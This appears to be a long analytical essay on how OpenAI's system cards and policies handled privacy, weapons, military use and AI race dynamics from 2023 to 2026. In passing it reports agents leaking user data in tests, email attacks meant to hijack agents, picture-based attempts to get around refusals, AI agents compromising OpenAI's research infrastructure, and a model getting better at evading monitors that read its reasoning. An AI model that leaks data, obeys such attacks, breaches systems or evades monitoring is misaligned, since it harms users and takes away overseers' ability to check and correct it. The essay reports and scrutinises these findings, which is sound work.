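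Some detail about sources now appears in a separate document, the public summary of training content that the EU's AI Act requires. In it, OpenAI names its web crawler, GPTBot, and says it is designed to respect robots.txt, a file website owners use to tell crawlers what to avoid. This gives some control to site owners but none to people whose names and home towns appear on sites they don't own.

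OpenAI also released a privacy tool outside the cards in April 2026, called Privacy Filter. It is a small model that developers can download and use to find and mask personal details in text, such as names, addresses and account numbers. This could keep a good deal of private information out of databases and training sets. It is less suited to the 2023 problem, because text can identify a person without any of those details, as in "the only woman dentist in the village".

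In the Astra card itself, privacy now mostly means that an AI agent should not leak its user's data. In the simulated-office tests, OpenAI counted how often the model did so:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without a policy on when to ask the user's permission | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| With the policy, as users normally get it | 8.8% | 4.5% |

Asking permission helped the older model considerably but made no real difference to Astra, so Astra's remaining leaks are probably a kind the policy does not catch.

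Later in September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", agents that run continuously and handle a user's email, messages and recurring work. In each of 100 test runs, it sent them 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks meant to make them reveal information, forward mail or divert payments. No attack succeeded. The agents did less well at keeping tasks separate. When OpenAI increased the number of tasks between the first and the last from five to ten, the share of runs with a moderate violation, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. OpenAI thought a reasonable user might not strongly object to moderate violations, and it found no severe ones.

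This testing is serious, and it matters more as people give agents access to their inboxes. It protects users from the agent and from attackers, but it does not cover a dot whose owner asks it to find out where a former partner lives.

### Refusing to help with weapons

OpenAI had almost no material on conventional weapons to drop. Since the 2023 footnote, they have appeared mostly as examples in refusal tests. OpenAI worried that GPT-4V users might get around the safeguards by putting the question "How do I build a bomb?" in a picture, so it added software that reads and checks text in images. In its tests, it also replaced words in harmful written requests with pictures, such as a knife for "kill".

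One outside tester used deep research to find the social media accounts and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. OpenAI then had testers try to get risky advice, such as help planning an attack, from several models that could browse the web. The testers ranked deep research as safer than GPT-4o in about 59% of comparisons, but o3-mini as slightly safer than deep research.

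OpenAI also turned the conversations into an automatic test. Deep research gave a safe answer 67% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for o1. The testers had chosen these cases because they were hard, so the results are a poor measure of ordinary use. Still, the released product failed a third of them, on a subject where a tool that gathers scattered information could really help an attacker.

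In 2026 the closest thing to a weapons score is a row called "violent illicit behaviour". GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.926, GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.971, GPT-5.5 0.979 and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol 0.959. These scores do not form a trend. OpenAI says scores from different cards are generally not comparable, and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.926 in its own card but 0.901 in the August one. OpenAI does not say what share of the test cases involve guns or explosives, so a model could get worse at refusing questions about firearms and better at refusing questions about poison with no change in its score.

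OpenAI's tests for Astra are more realistic. In some of the new conversations, no single message shows that the user intends violence, and the model has to notice it from the whole exchange. OpenAI also tested these with "safety context", a system that brings together warning signs from a user's separate conversations, and reported significant gains on every set. The system combines remarks that mean little by themselves into a picture of one person, which is roughly what the privacy section of the GPT-4 system card warned that strangers might do with the model. Detecting a planned attack is a much easier purpose to defend, but OpenAI's own safeguards now raise the same privacy question.

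### The contrast with biology

The tests for biological weapons are far more extensive than these. In the GPT-5.5 card, violent illicit behaviour has one row in the table of difficult requests, while the assessment of biological and chemical capability has ten subsections, including outside evaluations by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. OpenAI also offered outsiders a reward for finding ways round its biological safeguards.

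OpenAI's biological tests measure what a model can do and compare it with people. For a test on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, described in the GPT-5.2 card, 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience answered the same questions. The conventional-weapons tests, whereas, measure whether the model refuses. OpenAI has not reported whether a model helps a beginner build a bomb or plan a shooting faster than a search engine would, the comparison the GPT-4 card made for unconventional weapons.

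There is a reasonable case for spending more on biology, because one engineered virus could kill far more people than one gun. This justifies running fewer capability tests for conventional weapons, but it is a weaker argument for running none. An attack that killed twenty people would be a disaster but would fall far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm. Some attackers can easily get a weapon but don't know how to choose a target or avoid the police, and a model may help them more with those questions than with the weapon itself.

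### Weapons and military use in the rules

OpenAI's rules on weapons are in its usage policies, which customers must follow. Until January 2024, the policies banned "military and warfare" as well as weapons development. OpenAI then replaced the detailed list with a few general principles and dropped the reference to the military. One principle prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. The Intercept, a news site, reported the change on 12 January. OpenAI replied that it had wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply, and that some national security work fitted its mission. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software.

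The old rule excluded military customers, so, read literally, it barred an army from using ChatGPT even for payroll. The new rule allowed that because it prohibited a kind of act instead, but it did not specify how closely the software could be involved with weapons.

OpenAI's agreements since then have moved closer to weapons. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a company that makes drones and other military systems, to improve defences against drone attacks. OpenAI presented this as protecting American personnel. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for both "warfighting" and office work. OpenAI's own examples were milder, such as health care for service members and cyber defence, and it said every use had to comply with its policies.

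In October 2025 OpenAI made its policies more explicit about conventional weapons than they had been in 2023. They now prohibited the "development, procurement, or use" of weapons and named conventional weapons. They also prohibited national security and intelligence uses that OpenAI had not reviewed and approved. For government work, much now depended on OpenAI's approval, and the public cannot see how OpenAI decides.

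At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks and published part of the contract. The contract allows the department to use the models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so the government could not loosen the limit by changing them later. It also said it would provide the models only through the cloud, keep its own safety systems running and involve staff with security clearances.

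These are real restrictions, but the one on autonomous weapons is only as strict as the rules it refers to. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and does not ban autonomous weapons. A few days later, OpenAI stated in a footnote to the GPT-5.4 Thinking card that its usage policies "apply universally to OpenAI services". The footnote does not explain how a universal ban on using weapons fits with a contract for all lawful military purposes.

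### How much harm is left

OpenAI can enforce a usage rule by closing an account, and it can repeat a refusal test on its next model. Outsiders cannot rerun the tests, because OpenAI built them from private conversations, and they cannot inspect a classified network.

The GPT-5.4 Thinking card includes one estimate of how often the model's replies would break OpenAI's policies. OpenAI took recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and used automatic labels to count violations. It estimated that about 229 replies per million would break the policy on violent wrongdoing (99.9771% would comply), up from 198 for GPT-5.2 Thinking (99.9802%). OpenAI called the method imperfect, and the figures leave out other safeguards that would stop some of these replies.

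This estimate is more useful than a score on difficult prompts because it reflects ordinary use. But it counts replies rather than injuries, does not cover soldiers who aren't ChatGPT users, and does not separate questions about rifles from those about other kinds of violence. OpenAI made the same estimate for ten other categories, including harassment, self-harm and emotional reliance, but not for personal data.

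## 2023 to 2026: racing, release timing and AI that speeds up AI research

The GPT-4 system card used the term "acceleration" for the danger that releasing a model makes other companies hurry. OpenAI can't measure this danger with refusal tests, such as checking whether a model declines to help with a bomb. The card reported that OpenAI's forecasters predicted a further six-month delay would reduce acceleration. OpenAI released GPT-4 without that delay, so the only evidence on the forecast is what rivals did next.

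### After the launch of GPT-4

Rivals released or announced several products within a week of GPT-4's launch, but they can hardly have been reacting to it, because such products take longer than that to build. On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI launched GPT-4, Anthropic opened its chatbot Claude to customers and Google announced AI features for Gmail and Docs. Google let the public try its own chatbot, Bard, a week later. If these companies were reacting to OpenAI, it was to ChatGPT, released the previous November.

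On launch day, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, revealed that its Bing search engine had been running an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks. If OpenAI had held GPT-4 back until September, rivals could still have studied it through Bing, unless Microsoft had also withdrawn that product.

The later releases are harder to interpret. Google released its PaLM 2 model in May, Meta released Llama 2, which anyone could download, in July, and Google released Gemini in December with a benchmark-by-benchmark comparison against GPT-4. GPT-4 had clearly become the model competitors wanted to beat. But Google was already alarmed by ChatGPT, and might have built Gemini just as fast if GPT-4 had appeared six months later.

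On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter described the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race" and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. OpenAI had written in February that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The letter quoted this and argued that the point had come. Elon Musk, who had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier in March, was one of the first to sign.

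OpenAI published a statement on its approach to safety on 5 April 2023. It said it had waited more than six months to release GPT-4 and that longer waits might sometimes be necessary. It also said companies and policymakers would have to govern AI worldwide so that nobody cut corners to get ahead. About a week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded at an MIT event to the letter calling for a pause. He agreed that safety standards should rise as models improve, but said the letter lacked most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. No major laboratory announced a pause.

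These events do not show whether the forecasters were right, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had waited. They do not test the letter's proposal either. The forecasters considered one company delaying a finished product, while the letter called for every company to stop training new ones. If only one company delays, its rivals have time to catch up, which may make them more relaxed or more eager.

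Part of the forecast could still have been checked. OpenAI had asked the forecasters about concrete indicators of acceleration under several versions of the launch, one of which presumably resembled the actual launch. If they had given, for example, a 60% chance that a rival would release a model as good as GPT-4 within a year of an ordinary launch, outsiders could have compared that number with events. Forecasters who did well would have earned some trust in their predictions about a delay. OpenAI published neither the indicators nor the probabilities.

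### The estimates that did not follow

In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI said it was working on more reliable estimates of acceleration. It does not appear to have published such estimates or another forecast of how one of its releases would affect competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on the forecasting, left the company and later co-wrote "AI 2027", a scenario about an AI race.

OpenAI continued to discuss race dynamics in its policy writing. *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) proposed that leading laboratories agree on shared safety principles and share, among other things, ways to reduce race dynamics. This was a recommendation to the industry, and OpenAI did not attach it to a model or estimate how much its own launches contributed to the problem.

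### Two kinds of acceleration

By then OpenAI mostly used "acceleration" to mean a model's ability to speed up AI research. The idea was already in the GPT-4 card's section on economic impacts, where OpenAI wrote that AI might speed up the development of better AI, "as discussed in the Acceleration section". The acceleration section doesn't discuss this idea. It covers competition between developers and forecasts of how they and other countries would react to the launch.

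OpenAI can count how many experiments its staff run with and without AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves). Measuring a race between companies is harder because OpenAI would have to know why another company moved a launch forward, and that company has little reason to explain.

The two kinds of acceleration also reinforce each other. A company that believes a rival's models are about to speed up the rival's research has a strong reason to rush its own work. And a model that helps OpenAI's researchers can also help anyone who buys access to it, including people building competing models.

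### The AI self-improvement category

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI defined both thresholds for AI self-improvement by comparison with 2024:

- **High:** the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant.
- **Critical:** the model can improve itself with no human help. OpenAI would recognise this either by a research agent better than any human scientist, or by progress. A leap like the one from its o1 model to o3 would have to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, about four weeks, and OpenAI would have to keep up that pace for several months.

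For a model at High, the framework requires strong security controls to prevent theft. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out sufficient safeguards.

In November 2026 OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its High tier for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol, the other model in the release, had not. The decision made headlines, including EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). In the passage of the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI calls Astra the first model "we are deploying externally" to meet the threshold, so an unreleased model could have met it earlier.

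OpenAI based this rating on evaluations specific to the High threshold. The card lists these separately from assessments that OpenAI ran only for information. The next section of Mowshowitz's outline covers a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Such tests provide only indirect evidence, because the threshold concerns the effect on researchers' work. OpenAI published more direct evidence the day after the launch, in the second of two reports on its own research.

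Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting the rating "rather than dodging". In response to the rating, OpenAI had increased its monitoring and checked the model's alignment. He called these measures "not nothing" but doubted they would be enough if it mattered most. The same card supports his doubt, since OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, in at least some tests.

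The High threshold covers only the help that OpenAI's own researchers get. By the company's own rating, it now sells outsiders a model as useful as an experienced research engineer. OpenAI strengthened its protections against distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers. But a rival's engineers can also speed up their work by using the model to write code and run experiments, which those protections do not target. This raises again the 2023 question of how a release affects other developers, which the rating does not measure.

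### OpenAI's reports on its own research

OpenAI published the first report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, on 6 September 2026, three days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. The company announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". By this it meant an AI that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would occupy a skilled researcher for a few days. Its next goal was to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

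The second report has the same main title and the subtitle "The jagged frontier". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as it is also called, came out on 18 November and covers October. Between the two, the use of agents grew quickly:

| | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's use of agents per day, at list prices | More than $600 | $2,400 |
| Heavy users | More than $7,000 at the 90th percentile | Up to $23,000 |
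| Running time of agents, in eight-hour workdays | 3.1 for every workday of human labour | 5.7 per researcher per day |

The $23,000 figure comes from Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), and the other October figures come from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For a typical researcher, $2,400 a day would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. Customers would pay that price, but OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower.

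These are measures of activity. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the August figure as more than three days of research output for each day of human work. But OpenAI had counted how long its agents ran, and an agent can run all night without producing anything useful. Kahn also wrote that several teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems, whereas OpenAI said that attendance had fallen at several teams' office hours and that one team had stopped holding them.

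In October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that the mix of tasks had changed as well as the models, which could greatly affect these rates. Agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. At those rates, agents given one check for every nine coding tasks would succeed about 30% of the time overall. With four checks for every six coding tasks, they would succeed about 47% of the time without having improved at either job.

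Researchers valued the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's staff to have the best agents for three months. In interviews, researchers still criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI asked about, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

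That last step matters most for the Critical threshold, since full self-improvement requires models to come up with ideas as well as carry them out. In September OpenAI wrote that people still set research priorities and that high-level planning was a minimal part of agents' work. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

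Anthropic has also published such numbers. It estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, where "led" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged AI assistance the likely cause of most of the increase. OpenAI's Critical threshold is a fivefold speed-up. METR's estimate and OpenAI's threshold differ in method and baseline, and Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, but the comparison suggests that Anthropic was some way short of that level.

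OpenAI said it published the report to inform public debate, and it argued that the law should require it and other companies to track progress towards self-improvement publicly. The report is a better basis for scrutiny than the 2023 forecast, which had no numbers. But it may also encourage competitors to invest more. OpenAI worried in 2022 that even a preview of DALL·E 2 would do this, and a report that agents do nearly half of certain research tasks is an even stronger reason for a competitor to buy more chips.

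### What happens when one model slows down

The September report also comes closer than anything else OpenAI has published to measuring the effects of a delay, though on its own work rather than its rivals'. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release.

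On 7 August, early signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking led to further restrictions on that model alone. In the following week, the computing power OpenAI gave to Astra-class models in these workloads fell by 59.2%. Its allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2%.

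OpenAI concluded that computing power will shift to other uses when new controls restrict one of them. This weakens the case for delaying a single release to slow AI down. If OpenAI had held GPT-4 back until September 2023, it could have spent those months training something else. A delay might still have reduced the pressure on rivals, which is what the forecasters were asked about. Also, one week at one company cannot show what a six-month delay would do.

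### The clause on rivals' releases

OpenAI added a rule about competitors to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It set four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has really changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
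- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

For example, suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests about viruses, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only half. Someone OpenAI turns away can use the rival's model, so OpenAI's strict safeguards now prevent less harm but still block some legitimate scientists. OpenAI could then relax its safeguards, though not to the rival's level.

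Fortune (2025) quoted critics including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter. He saw the change as part of a race to the bottom. In the 2023 system card, OpenAI had considered how its own release might lower other companies' standards, and had treated racing as something it could help to prevent. Under the clause, OpenAI considers when other companies' releases justify lowering its own standards.

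The objection is strong, although it overlooks that the framework gives avoiding a race to the bottom as the reason for the fourth condition. A company that always keeps stronger safeguards than its least careful rival cannot start the decline. But if every developer adopts the same rule, the least careful one determines how far the others may lower their safeguards. Anthropic's safety policy had contained a similar provision since 2024. The third condition is the real protection, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met it.

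OpenAI has probably not used the clause, since the second condition requires it to announce any adjustment and it does not appear to have done so. The framework was still in force in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026), in a document about new legal requirements, called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI delayed a release in 2026 for reasons unrelated to rivals. In August, it announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), where it wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. Some of the larger training runs for future versions stayed on hold until 28 August.

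On 3 September, OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access. Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers and accepted that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

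*Path to Astra* explains a release decision much more clearly than OpenAI did for GPT-4. It sets out the danger, the threshold the model had crossed, the safeguards and the dates on which work stopped and restarted. In 2023 OpenAI had asked forecasters about the timing of the GPT-4 release and its publicity. *Path to Astra* explains the timing entirely by what the model could do and whether OpenAI could control it, and does not give competitors' possible reactions as a reason.

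OpenAI publicised the launch of GPT-6 Astra heavily, although the 2023 forecasters had predicted that a quieter launch would reduce acceleration. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, called it the world's most intelligent model, and the company said it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). OpenAI had a fair point in 2023 that quiet launches achieve little when anyone can see what a product does, but a company worried about provoking its rivals would not usually name one it claimed to have surpassed.

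Companies that delay releases also risk losing ground to competitors. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a short analyst note on the launch, describes OpenAI as trying to recover after its pace of releases had fallen behind its rivals'. OpenAI had spent part of that summer on safety work it considered necessary.

### Slowing down together

Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for a slowdown in an essay called "An Alien Mind". He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He also wanted the companies' voluntary frameworks to become mandatory, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies.

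Kahn pointed out that the essay's argument was partly circular. Pachocki thought the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly was to build defences against dangerous AI, so he was proposing more powerful AI as the remedy for powerful AI. The position is consistent if defensive work can go ahead while other work waits, but it gives every company a reason to exempt itself, because each can describe its next model as a defence.

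A company that slows down alone may only fall behind its rivals, but companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking competition law, which prohibits rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Acting for the sake of safety is not much of a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold talks on safety. Altman thought safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

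The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that people who pay for chatbots had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly backing slower development. The plaintiffs have a difficult case, because American courts require evidence of an actual agreement, not just of competitors saying or doing similar things. Pachocki's essay and OpenAI's two-week pause look like decisions the company made alone. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage executives from publicly calling for everyone to slow down.

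In November, according to EconoTimes, non-profits in California sued five groups of AI developers to stop them from building or releasing more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from directing research into such systems on their own. Companies could therefore be sued both for supporting a slowdown and for not slowing down.

### The Charter's promise

OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter, which it quoted in the GPT-4 card, to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. This is the only promise OpenAI has made to leave a race. The company still published the Charter in September 2026, when Franzen linked to it for OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn the promise.

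It is hard to see how the promise could now take effect. It applies when another project is close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra probably marks the arrival of AGI. If OpenAI believes it got there first, the clause does not require it to assist anyone. Critics could answer that a competitor such as Anthropic, which also presents itself as safety-conscious, may have met the typical trigger earlier by having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI has never said publicly which projects would qualify or how it would estimate their chances.

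OpenAI also seems to have written the Charter clause for a race with one clear leader. When several companies are nearly level and overtake one another every few months, the clause does not require any of them to stop. OpenAI planned to settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", but after the September lawsuit, two competitors would need careful legal advice before agreeing that one of them will stop competing.
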